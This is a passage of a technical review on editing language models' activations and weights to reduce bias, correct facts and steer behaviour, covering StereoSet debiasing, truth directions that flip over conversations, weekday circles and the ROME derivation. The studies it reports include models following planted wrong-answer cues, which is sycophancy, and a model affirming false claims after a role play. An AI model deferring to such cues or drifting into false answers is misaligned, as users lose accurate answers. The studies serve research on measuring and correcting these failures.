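In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tried a much more local edit on Gemma 2B, a small Google model from 2024. They changed only the last token's activation in one layer, though in 500 of its 2,048 dimensions. They trained this subspace so that copying its contents from one applicant to another would change the decision just as swapping their names would. On college admissions, this worked 85% of the time. To remove the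 bias, they then gave all applicants the same average contents in this subspace.

Nguyen and Tan's bias score runs from 0 to 50 and measures how much the decision on one application varies across names typical of four racial groups. Their edit lowered it from 13.54 to 5.75 for admissions and from 8.55 to 5.31 for hiring, where they used a different layer. Deleting the subspace instead brought the hiring score to 0, but only because the model rejected everyone. Deleting 500 random dimensions had the same result. A subspace trained on admissions also reduced bias in hiring. But when they put the admissions data into a bulleted list instead of running text, the edit cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%.

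### Four methods on a test of stereotypes

Results are much worse on StereoSet, a benchmark that measures whether a model finds stereotyped sentences more likely than others. One item begins "My neighbor is Hispanic" and offers three continuations: "He doesn't speak English", "He went to college and is a teacher", and the irrelevant "Dogs have funny tails". The stereotype score $S$ is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotyped continuation a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one, and the ideal is 50. The coherence score $L$ is based on how often the model prefers meaningful continuations to irrelevant ones, and the ideal is 100. A combined score multiplies the two:

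$$L \times \frac{\min(S,\ 100 - S)}{50}.$$

A model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets $90 \times 40/50 = 72$.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) uses StereoSet to test four methods on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. "Logit steering" removes a bias direction from the activations in the second-to-last layer. "Activation patching" removes it from the last five layers (elsewhere the name means copying activations between runs). BiasEdit changes weights in the second-to-last layer. The fourth method adds an instruction to the prompt, with examples such as "An engineer could be any gender". Chand and colleagues aimed each method at gender, race, religion and profession in turn, and measured all four biases every time. The 160 interventions gave 160 measurements of the targeted bias and 480 of the others.

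The combined score improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases for the targeted bias, and got significantly worse in 31.5% of cases for untargeted biases. Interventions against racial bias lowered the combined score for race by 1.70 points on average, and the score for profession by 3.20. Averaged over all interventions, coherence fell in seven of the ten models, and generally fell more in the smaller models. Qwen2.5 3B became both less coherent and more biased, as its stereotype score rose.

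BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of runs, compared with 45% for prompting, 42.5% for activation patching and 35% for logit steering. These figures count any decrease, so a method that shifted the scores at random would succeed about half the time. Only BiasEdit did better than that, and it was the only one of the four trained on StereoSet sentences.

Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to entanglement, meaning that models learn race, religion and gender from texts in which they occur together, so changing one disturbs the others. This is plausible, but noise could account for some of the pattern. Religion had the largest side effects in both directions, and it has only 78 items, so one changed answer moves its stereotype score by 1.3 points. Chand and colleagues also mention the small number of items as a possible cause.

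The two direction edits also had a weaker starting point than the one for hiring. Chand and colleagues computed each direction from the final layer's activations, using pairs such as "He is" and "She is", and then deleted it from other layers, where the concept may lie along a different direction. Karvonen and Marks computed a separate direction for every layer. Chand and colleagues also chose the direction along which the differences between paired phrases varied most. A standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average difference, which here is what all the pairs have in common. If theirs did so, it may have discarded most of the gender direction before the search began.

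### How BiasEdit rewrites weights

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, train small "editor" networks to change a model's weights. They start with a pair of sentences such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and "Girls tend to be more determined than boys". From the model's probabilities for the two sentences they compute a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the imbalance between them. An editor network takes the gradient for one feed-forward layer as input and produces a shift, which is added to that layer's second weight matrix. Training adjusts only the editors, so that the model with shifted weights has a low value of

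$$\mathrm{KL}(P_s \,\|\, P_a) + \mathrm{KL}(P_a \,\|\, P_s) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(P_m^{\text{old}} \,\|\, P_m^{\text{new}}).$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are equal. $P_s$ and $P_a$ are the edited model's probabilities for the stereotyped and the anti-stereotyped sentence. The loss includes the divergence in both orders, so it pulls the two probabilities towards each other without making either one the target. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, limits the edit's effect on other text by comparing the model's probabilities before and after the edit for a meaningless sentence, "Girls tend to be more fish than boys".

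Without the last term, a model could achieve a low loss by giving both meaningful sentences equally low probabilities. When Xu and colleagues left it out, the coherence of GPT2-medium fell by 52 to 62 points, compared with 2 to 9 points when they included it. But the term only keeps the probability of the meaningless sentence from changing. Nothing in the loss directly stops both meaningful sentences from becoming less likely, which may be why some coherence is still lost.

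In Llama 3 8B, BiasEdit moved the stereotype score from 72.3 to 49.2 for gender, from 65.0 to 53.5 for race and from 60.9 to 51.1 for religion. Iterative null-space projection, which repeatedly removes classifier directions, lowered the gender score only to 68.2. But BiasEdit also reduced Llama's coherence by 10 to 13 points, and its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, from 70.0% to 65.2%. Xu and colleagues report "little to no impact" on language modeling. This understates the losses in Llama 3, though Gemma-2b lost only 4 to 5 points of coherence and almost no accuracy on BoolQ.

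With these figures, the combined score for gender in Llama 3 rises from 53 to 81. That is far better than Chand and colleagues usually got, but the two groups tested different things. Xu and colleagues filled a blank within one sentence, while Chand and colleagues used a separate sentence that follows the context. Xu and colleagues also reported results for the best-performing choice of layers in each model, whereas Chand and colleagues always edited the second-to-last layer. Xu and colleagues had the editors produce each edit from a batch of test sentences, so their main scores seem closer to efficacy (success on the examples used for the edit) than to generalization.

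A further test, which replaced the key words with synonyms, casts doubt on the measure itself. Before any editing, this substitution lowered Llama 3's gender score from 72.3 to 45.4, and all four models scored between 45 and 53. Much of the apparent gender bias therefore depended on particular words, although some of the automatically chosen synonyms may have been unnatural. On the reworded sentences, editing moved Mistral's gender score from 48.2 to 58.2, further from the ideal.

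### Bias as a side effect of correcting facts

Editing a model's weights can also introduce bias unintentionally. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, a 2024 paper by Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues, examined this with 3,516 edits to facts about people, such as their gender, citizenship or field of work. The study used models from 2021 to 2023, including GPT-J and Llama 2, and three editing methods: fine-tuning, which continues training on the new fact; MEND, which uses editor networks that Xu and colleagues later adapted; and MEMIT, which rewrites several feed-forward layers.

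First they changed one property of a person and asked GPT-J about another. Before the edits, the model gave the right field of work for 24% of the people whose gender they would change. After the gender change, it was right for 17% with fine-tuning, 7% with MEMIT and 2% with MEND. At least part of this loss may come from general damage to the model's information about the person, rather than from stereotypes about which fields men and women work in, because changing the place of birth with MEMIT also lowered accuracy on the field of work, from 22% to 12%.

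The texts that GPT-J wrote after MEMIT edits are stronger evidence of bias. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of texts from before and after an edit, and found significantly more sexism after edits to a person's gender and more xenophobia, racism and classism after edits to citizenship. After one edit, the model began its description of the physicist Arthur Schawlow by calling him "a female cat". Most of the gender edits turned men into women, and most of the citizenship edits turned Europeans into citizens of Asian, Middle Eastern or African countries. The comparison therefore can't show whether edits in the other direction would do similar harm.

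Halevy and colleagues also checked facts about people the edit did not mention. After they changed one person's citizenship with MEND, GPT-J became less confident about the citizenship of Black people from African countries and East Asian people from Asian countries. Its confidence about citizens of North American countries held up regardless of race. Halevy and colleagues suggest that the model had firmer knowledge of people in North America because its training data contained more about the region. An ordinary specificity score would hide this difference between groups because it averages over all unrelated facts.

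### Why the hiring edit succeeded

One reason is that the hiring study and StereoSet measure different things. Suppose an edit hid race from a model perfectly. The two prompts in the hiring study differ only in details that signal race or gender, so a model that can't use those details must give both candidates the same answer, and the gap disappears. In StereoSet, the model compares two continuations of the same context, such as "He doesn't speak English" and "He went to college and is a teacher". With race hidden, it would still assign one a higher probability because of its length, its wording or how common such statements are. These preferences need not split evenly over the whole test, so even a perfect edit could leave the stereotype score at 60.

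The concept differs too, because the hiring edit neutralizes an attribute of a person, while StereoSet also tests associations the model has learned, such as between an occupation and a character trait. Karvonen and Marks say that they don't aim to remove such associations, and that their edited models may still link "nurse" with caregiving. The two biases may also have different origins. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. Post-training made the advantages of female and Black candidates about five times as large, so most of the hiring bias in these models does not come directly from the stereotypes in ordinary text.

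A model can also make fair decisions while treating users unequally internally. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction for a user's expertise by comparing statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those by beginners. Adding it to the activations raised Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. They report that mentioning a user's race or gender also shifted activations along this direction, even though the answers stayed about equally complex. The evidence for this shift is weaker than for the hiring result, because they also report no significant differences by race or gender in a note under their main chart.

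The effect of the number of edited layers is harder to judge. Chand and colleagues succeeded in 17 of 40 runs when they edited five layers and in 14 of 40 when they edited one, a difference that could easily be chance. Xia (2025), in *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation*, shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 16 only, and 97% of the answers to stereotype questions became unusable. But this is a short preprint by a single author, and the method added a fixed vector instead of moving activations to a midpoint. Nguyen and Tan cut racial bias by more than half by editing one layer, so a single layer can sometimes be enough for partial success.

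Which layers are edited may matter more than how many. Wang and colleagues found that post-training hardly changed the effect of race and gender on hiring in the early layers of Olmo-3 32B, but changed it strongly in the deeper ones. If other models work similarly, an edit that starts in the first layer removes race before the model uses it. By the second-to-last layer, the model may already have turned "Hispanic" into a higher score for certain words. Those scores lie along other directions, so deleting the race direction there leaves them in place.

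None of these studies varies one factor while keeping the others fixed. The hiring study used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, and Chand and colleagues used models with at most 7 billion, so model size could also explain part of the difference in results. Testing the all-layer midpoint edit on StereoSet and the late-layer deletion on the resumes would separate the effect of the method from that of the measure. If the argument about paired prompts is right, the midpoint edit would do much worse on StereoSet than it did on hiring, even in the same model.

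## Concepts whose direction changes with the context

Karvonen and Marks's hiring edit carried over from synthetic descriptions to real resumes, but Nguyen and Tan's admissions edit failed on a bulleted list. An edit fitted on one kind of text works on another only if the direction means the same thing in both. Some directions change meaning even within a single conversation.

### False answers on the "factual" side

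Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction that separates true answers from false ones in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They used yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They recorded the activation at the answer token and trained a linear classifier on 90% of the questions to tell true answers from false ones. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the classifier's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, the margin for a set of questions is

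$$\sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right],$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the true answer and $a_i^{-}$ the false one. A negative margin means that the false answers lie further towards the "factual" end than the true ones.

In a first test, a user told the model that it was opposite day and asked it to answer every question with the opposite of the truth. The margin on new questions shrank after this instruction and turned negative after two example answers. A direction for ethical and unethical answers flipped in the same way. Perhaps the classifier had only learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which in an ordinary prompt is the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained it with opposite-day versions of the questions included, so that the new direction separated true from false in both settings.

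They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation with another model about whether it was conscious. The other was a role play in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. On general science questions, the margin stayed roughly where it was. On questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it became negative in both cases. Gemma's own answers changed too, as its accuracy shows:

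| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The correct answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute, so the chakras result is the more convincing of the two.

These shifts took a few turns, but they can happen faster. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. Lampinen and colleagues also extended the chakras conversation with one exchange in which the user asks the model to review its answers and the model criticizes them. This moved the margin much of the way back, though not above zero.

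Holding the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, instead of replaying another model's words, gave similar results. The topic alone doesn't explain the flip either. A science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed the margin, and a story about a language model becoming conscious changed it much less than the conversations did. The flip appeared in every layer where the classifier reliably separated true from false. It was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4B version. Contrast-consistent search, which finds the direction without labels, was no more robust, and after a conversation it often did worse than chance even on general facts.

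Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role rather than changing what it believes. The argument between the two copies fits this explanation well, since a stored belief probably wouldn't reverse with every message. But they tested only a few conversations, and they don't know what mechanism causes the flip.

Their steering test shows the consequences for editing most clearly. They fitted another direction at the token just before the answer, where it predicts whether the model will say "Yes". Adding this direction to the activations in an empty prompt pushed the model towards "Yes". Adding it after the chakras conversation pushed the model towards "No", but adding it after the consciousness conversation still pushed it towards "Yes". A vector that works in one long conversation may therefore fail in another. Deleting a direction is safer than adding one when the sign can flip,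 because deletion removes the component whether it is positive or negative. But deletion fails if the model now represents the concept along a different direction.

### When the direction itself turns

In the conversation experiments, the original direction still worked for general facts, so the statements about chakras had moved along it. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared the directions themselves in *How Context Shapes Truth*. They had four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters write in support of a statement or against it, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. In each case they subtracted the activation for the false position from the activation for the true one, then measured the angle between the resulting vectors.

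Deleting the old direction leaves a share $\sin\theta$ of the new difference, where $\theta$ is the angle between the old and new directions. At 30 degrees, half the difference remains. Adarsh and colleagues found angles near 90 degrees in the early layers, though classifiers also had trouble detecting truth there, so there may have been little to compare. The angle was smallest in the middle layers but never zero. It was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed. This is a problem for anyone correcting a model's mistakes, because the correction often contradicts what the model has learned.

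Small changes in wording can also reverse a truth direction. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines directions that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. A classifier trained on statements that one number is larger than another was right about 7% of "smaller than" statements in a 13B model and 55% in a 70B model, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier given only the words, without any activations, scored 0%, so the 13B classifier had probably learned much more about wording than about truth. But when the training data included both kinds of comparison, the classifiers were right about 97% of statements on Spanish translations, where wording alone gave 49%. A direction can therefore work on a very different subject if the examples used to find it are varied enough.

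Bürger and colleagues proposed one explanation in 2024, that truth takes up two dimensions. One direction marks a statement as true whether or not it contains a negation, and the other reverses when the statement is negated. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measures both by layer and reports that, at layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the stable one about 10%. An edit fitted at that layer on statements without negations could easily push negated ones the wrong way.

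### Seven days in a plane

The days of the week need more than one direction even when the context stays the same. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active at the same time, such as separate markers for different breeds of dog. Someone editing the model could change such parts one at a time. A circle can't be split this way because its two coordinates constrain each other.

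Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped similar dictionary vectors and examined the activations that each group could reconstruct. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles in calendar order. They then intervened on the circles and found evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday. They still call the circles linear because each lies in a flat subspace, but that subspace has two dimensions.

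Suppose Monday sits at angle 0 on a circle of radius 1, and each following day is a seventh of a turn further round. The coordinates of day $k$, counting from 0, are $\cos(2\pi k/7)$ and $\sin(2\pi k/7)$. If an editor deletes the first coordinate, the second still has these values:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

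All seven values are different, so a later layer could still recover the day exactly. Even a linear classifier can do this: if $s$ is the remaining coordinate and $s_k$ its value for day $k$, the score $2s_k s - s_k^2$ is highest for the day whose value is nearest to $s$. The edit does make the days easier to confuse, because the two closest values are now 0.19 apart, while neighbouring days on the circle were 0.87 apart.

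Deleting the second coordinate instead leaves Tuesday and Sunday both at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday at −0.90. The model can no longer distinguish the days in each pair, but it can still distinguish Tuesday from Wednesday. Only deleting both coordinates moves all seven days to the same point.

In a real model, even removing the plane that contains the circle may not be enough. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that days and months have structure beyond the circle. This is clearest for months, which also form a wave in a third dimension. LEACE would handle the extra structure for days if the seven days were its labels, because it makes the mean representation the same for all seven days and can remove up to six directions.

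Context changes the directions between weekdays less than it changes the direction for truth. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, took tens of thousands of 16-token excerpts from web pages, each ending in a day of the week, and replaced that day with each of the other six. In Llama 3.1 8B, the earlier words mostly shifted all seven days together without turning the circle they form. The activations for any one day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, but subtracting the shared shift reduced the scatter to 0.23. An edit that changes Monday to Tuesday by adding the difference between their average activations should therefore work in most contexts. Moving every activation to Tuesday's average would be riskier, because it would erase the shift that the context caused.

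They also tested whether points between two days on the circle have any meaning. Engels and colleagues had found that "early" and "late" moved a day towards its neighbours, and suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. In the new experiments, however, clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance along a direction outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. The weekday circle therefore seems to hold seven separate states, with time of day along a different direction.

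### Biases introduced by the prompt

A hint such as "I think the answer is C" often makes a model miss a question it would otherwise get right. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this bias and six related ones in five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Other cues included an irrelevant fact that points to a wrong answer, worked examples with wrong labels, and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. For each bias, they took multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly without the cue. They averaged the activations for prompts where the model followed the cue, did the same for prompts where it did not, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction of that bias.

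If the biases shared one direction, a single edit could remove them all. In Qwen 2.5 7B, four of them had similar directions, with cosines between 0.72 and 0.85 (the cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones). These four were the suggested answer, the irrelevant fact, the wrongly labeled examples, and examples that share a misleading surface pattern. But this cluster was weak in Gemma and Mistral and not significant in OLMo or Llama, where the four had an average cosine of only 0.07. Biases that affect behavior in similar ways can also have different directions. The suggested answer and the fake earlier answer both anchor the model to a given option, yet their directions in Llama had a cosine of −0.25.

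Subtracting a bias's own direction corrected the most errors. In Llama, it corrected 29.2% of the errors that the cue had caused, compared with 21.9% for another bias's direction and 0.8% for a random one. In Qwen, the figures were 18.5%, 13.3% and 4.4%. Another bias's direction was about three quarters as effective in both models, even though the directions were much more alike in Qwen. This may be because the cosines compare directions across all layers at once, while only some layers may affect the answer. Whatever the reason, a low cosine is poor evidence that an edit for one bias will leave another unchanged.

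These corrections used the strength that worked best for each model, regardless of the damage. When the researchers required at least 90% of the answers that were correct despite the cue to stay correct, subtraction fixed only 7% to 20% of the errors. The model had answered all the same questions correctly without a cue before the edit, but subtraction made 2% to 6% of those answers wrong, compared with 1% for a random direction. If 100 of 1,000 such questions contained a cue, and it misled the model on 50 of them, even the best of these rates would correct only 10 answers and make 18 of the other 900 wrong. The edit is therefore worth using only where cues are common or can be detected.

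The directions also depend on how the model answers. All these results are for single-letter answers given immediately. In a pilot test that let models reason first, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues found a much weaker direction that was largely perpendicular to the original one. They mention this only briefly, without figures. Many current models reason before answering, so an edit fitted on immediate answers may have little effect on them.

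### Reasoning and recall after further training

Training can also change a direction. Some methods compute a direction that separates reasoning from recall only once, before reinforcement learning changes the model, and then keep it fixed. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested whether such a direction persists in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Nabi used 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length, and fitted a separate direction in each of the 28 layers.

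In the original model, a single direction in layer 18, the difference between the two groups' means, classified 99.75% of the questions correctly, as many as the best classifier using all 1,024 dimensions. Nabi repeated the analysis on a public version of the model trained on mathematics with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. A single direction again separated the groups almost perfectly, but the direction had changed. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged 0.453 across layers and fell to 0.173 around layer 15.

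At a cosine of 0.453, deleting the old direction from the trained model would leave 89% of the difference between the groups. The old direction might still sort the questions well, since it captures 45% of a very large difference, but Nabi tested each direction only on the model it came from. It is also unclear whether the direction has much to do with reasoning. A classifier using only word frequencies was right 96% of the time, and Nabi did not edit the model to see whether its behavior changed.

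Some training turns directions less than this. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues compared OLMo 2's bias directions after the first stage of instruction training with those in the final model, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.83.

### Refitting a direction or using several

A direction that no longer fits can be refitted. After further training, this takes fairly little data, since Nabi needed only 400 labeled questions to find the new direction. Refitting is harder during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues had already included opposite day in their training data, and this did not prevent the flip in the chakras conversation. Refitting on general facts halfway through would probably give much the same direction, because the old one still worked for those facts. The editor would have to realize that the conversation required labeled questions about chakras, and then get them.

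For concepts with several dimensions, the editor can use a subspace or follow a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) argues for moving activations along the weekday circle instead of in a straight line. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, an activation is 0.22 of the radius from the centre and far from any day. The curve passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, but to follow it the editor has to know its shape in advance. The layer also matters. *Spokes, not a Ring* found that moving round the circle changed the output smoothly when the edit was near the end of the model, but in abrupt steps when it was in layer 2.

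A third option is to let the edit depend on the input. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration*, took questions that a model had answered wrongly from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and compared the model's activations for the right and wrong options. Both the direction and the size of the necessary correction varied widely from question to question, so the researchers trained several small adapters, each of which computes its own low-dimensional change from the activation. Each training example updates only the adapter that already handles it best. In use, the system picks the adapter that makes the model most confident. A separate gate first makes a small trial change and measures how strongly it spreads through the later layers. If the effect is weak, the model runs unedited.

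In Llama 3 8B, this raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 28.7% to 61.8%, compared with 45.8% for a single adapter behind the same gate. The score on BBQ, a test of social bias, rose from 0.608 to 0.792. The gate was needed to preserve the score on the MMLU exam, which fell from 65.9% to 57.5% without the gate but was 66.6% with it. TruthfulQA accuracy was slightly higher without the gate, at 65.2%.

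The extra computation roughly doubles the wait for the first token, from 22 to 44 milliseconds, and slows later tokens by about 6%. An existing method with a single adapter is just as slow, so most of the delay doesn't come from having several. The bigger drawbacks are that the method needs labeled training data for every behavior the editor wants to change, and that it may choose the wrong adapter. Yu and colleagues prove that if a wrong choice adds at most $L$ to the loss and happens in a fraction $\eta$ of cases, several adapters beat one whenever the gain from specialization exceeds $L\eta$. Choosing by confidence keeps $\eta$ low only if confident answers tend to be right. That may not be true after a conversation like the one about chakras, and Yu and colleagues tested their method on separate benchmark questions rather than long conversations.

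## Rewriting one fact in one feed-forward layer

Shifting or deleting a direction in the activations has to be repeated every time the model runs, whereas a change to the weights is permanent. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the best-known way to change a single fact in the weights. Their standard example edits the model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They first searched for the part of the model that retrieves such facts, then rewrote one matrix there.

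### Causal tracing

GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers, completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model on this prompt in three ways. In the clean run, the researchers save every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. In the third kind of run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, for one token at one layer, and let the model compute the rest as usual. The indirect effect of that activation is

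$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

They repeat this for every token and every layer, so a ten-token prompt takes 480 restorations. The noise has to be strong, about three times the normal spread of the token vectors. With noise a third as strong, the model still answered almost as well as before, so there was little to restore.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject ("Needle" in the example) had the largest effect at layer 15, where it recovered an average of 8.7 of the lost percentage points. Restoring activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there.

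An activation is a running sum, so restoring it doesn't show which component supplied the useful part. The researchers therefore restored the outputs of feed-forward layers and attention separately. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more.

In another test, they froze the feed-forward layers' outputs for the last subject token at their corrupted values and restored activations as before. Restoring an activation in the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring one in a higher layer worked about as well as it had without the freeze. Freezing attention instead did not produce this contrast. They concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve stored facts about the subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention in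 later layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt.

The evidence points to a group of layers rather than a single one. Restoring the output of one feed-forward layer usually had a negligible effect, so the figures of 6.6 and 1.6 come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once. Meng and colleagues still chose to edit one layer because they conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg later found that models can hardly ever recall a fact with only one layer, which makes the conjecture doubtful as a description of how models store facts on their own. A strong enough change to one layer might still override the others.

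The pattern also has exceptions. For "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows Media Player", the first word of the name mattered rather than the last. In two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers had a more visible effect at the last subject token than in GPT-2. The researchers suggest that attention may play a larger part in storing facts in these two models.

### A feed-forward layer as a memory

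*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) had already compared these layers to a memory. If $x$ is the activation as a column vector, a feed-forward layer computes, apart from constant terms,

$$\text{FF}(x) = W\, f(W_{\text{in}}\,x).$$

Here each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ is a pattern, $f$ turns the match scores into firing strengths, and each column of $W$ is the vector that one neuron adds. An ordinary neural memory has the same formula, except that it converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A feed-forward layer doesn't, so many neurons can fire strongly at once.

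In that comparison, each neuron is a separate memory, but Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, $W$, as the memory. Their key $k$ is the whole list of firing strengths, and their value is the layer's whole output, $Wk$. The key is usually four times as long as the activation, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). On this view, the location of the Eiffel Tower depends on what $W$ does to one pattern of firing across thousands of neurons, so no single neuron holds it.

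### Deriving the update

Suppose that the layer stores many keys, which form the columns of a matrix $K$, and that the corresponding values form the columns of $V$. A single matrix can't reproduce them all exactly if there are more keys than dimensions, so assume that $W$ is the best compromise, the matrix that minimizes $\lVert WK - V\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W K K^\top = V K^\top.$$

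The edited matrix $W'$ has to send a chosen key $k$ to a new value $v$ and otherwise fit the stored pairs as well as possible. The method of Lagrange multipliers handles this by adding a term for the condition $W'k = v$, with an unknown vector $\Lambda$:

$$\tfrac12 \lVert W'K - V\rVert^2 - \Lambda^\top (W'k - v).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero gives $W'KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k^\top$. Subtracting the first equation removes $V$, and with $C = KK^\top$ what remains is $(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^\top$. Since $C$ is symmetric, this means

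$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top.$$

The condition $W'k = v$ then determines $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}.$$

The numerator is the difference between the output the editor wants for $k$ and the layer's current output for $k$. We get the same formula without assuming that $W$ was already the best fit if we look for the $W'$ that changes the layer's current outputs $WK$ as little as possible.

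For a small example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, $C = \text{diag}(4,1)$, $k = (1,1)$ and $v = (3,1)$. This $C$ would result from four stored keys at $(1,0)$ and one at $(0,1)$, so the first direction is common and the second is rare. Then $C^{-1}k = (0.25, 1)$ and $(C^{-1}k)^\top k = 1.25$. The missing output is $v - Wk = (2,0)$, so $\Lambda = (1.6, 0)$ and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1.6\\ 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.4 & 1.6\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

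The new matrix sends $(1,1)$ to $(3,1)$, as required. It moves the output for the common key $(1,0)$ by 0.4 and the output for the rare key $(0,1)$ by 1.6. Without $C$, the same calculation would move both by 1. Summed over the five stored keys, the squared change is $4 \times 0.16 + 2.56 = 3.2$ with $C$ and 5 without it. The covariance therefore reduces the total damage by shifting it onto rare keys, so a specificity test made up of common examples would miss much of it.

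### Where the key, the value and the covariance come from

Meng and colleagues edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, near the centre of the effect they had traced. To get the key for the Eiffel Tower, they ran the model on short random texts that end with "Eiffel Tower", recorded the firing strengths at the last token of each, and averaged them. Averaging over random texts makes the key less dependent on what comes before the name. Using the name alone lowered the method's overall score from 89.2 to 86.1.

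The value is harder to find because nobody knows in advance which output vector represents "in Rome". The researchers replaced the layer's output at the last subject token with an adjustable vector $v$ and optimized it by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, until the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome". A second term in the loss penalized any change in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model would still describe it as a tower. All the weights stay fixed during this search, and the formula changes $W$ only after the search has found $v$.

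The covariance $C$ comes from 100,000 keys recorded at every kind of token in Wikipedia articles, not just at names. The researchers could use an average instead of the sum $KK^\top$ because multiplying $C$ by a constant divides $C^{-1}k$ by that constant and multiplies $\Lambda$ by it, so the edit stays the same. They need to compute $C$ only once per layer. A whole edit to GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on one graphics card.

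### One direction in, one direction out

For any key $x$, the edited layer produces

$$W'x = Wx + s(x)\,(v - Wk), \qquad s(x) = \frac{(C^{-1}k)^\top x}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}.$$

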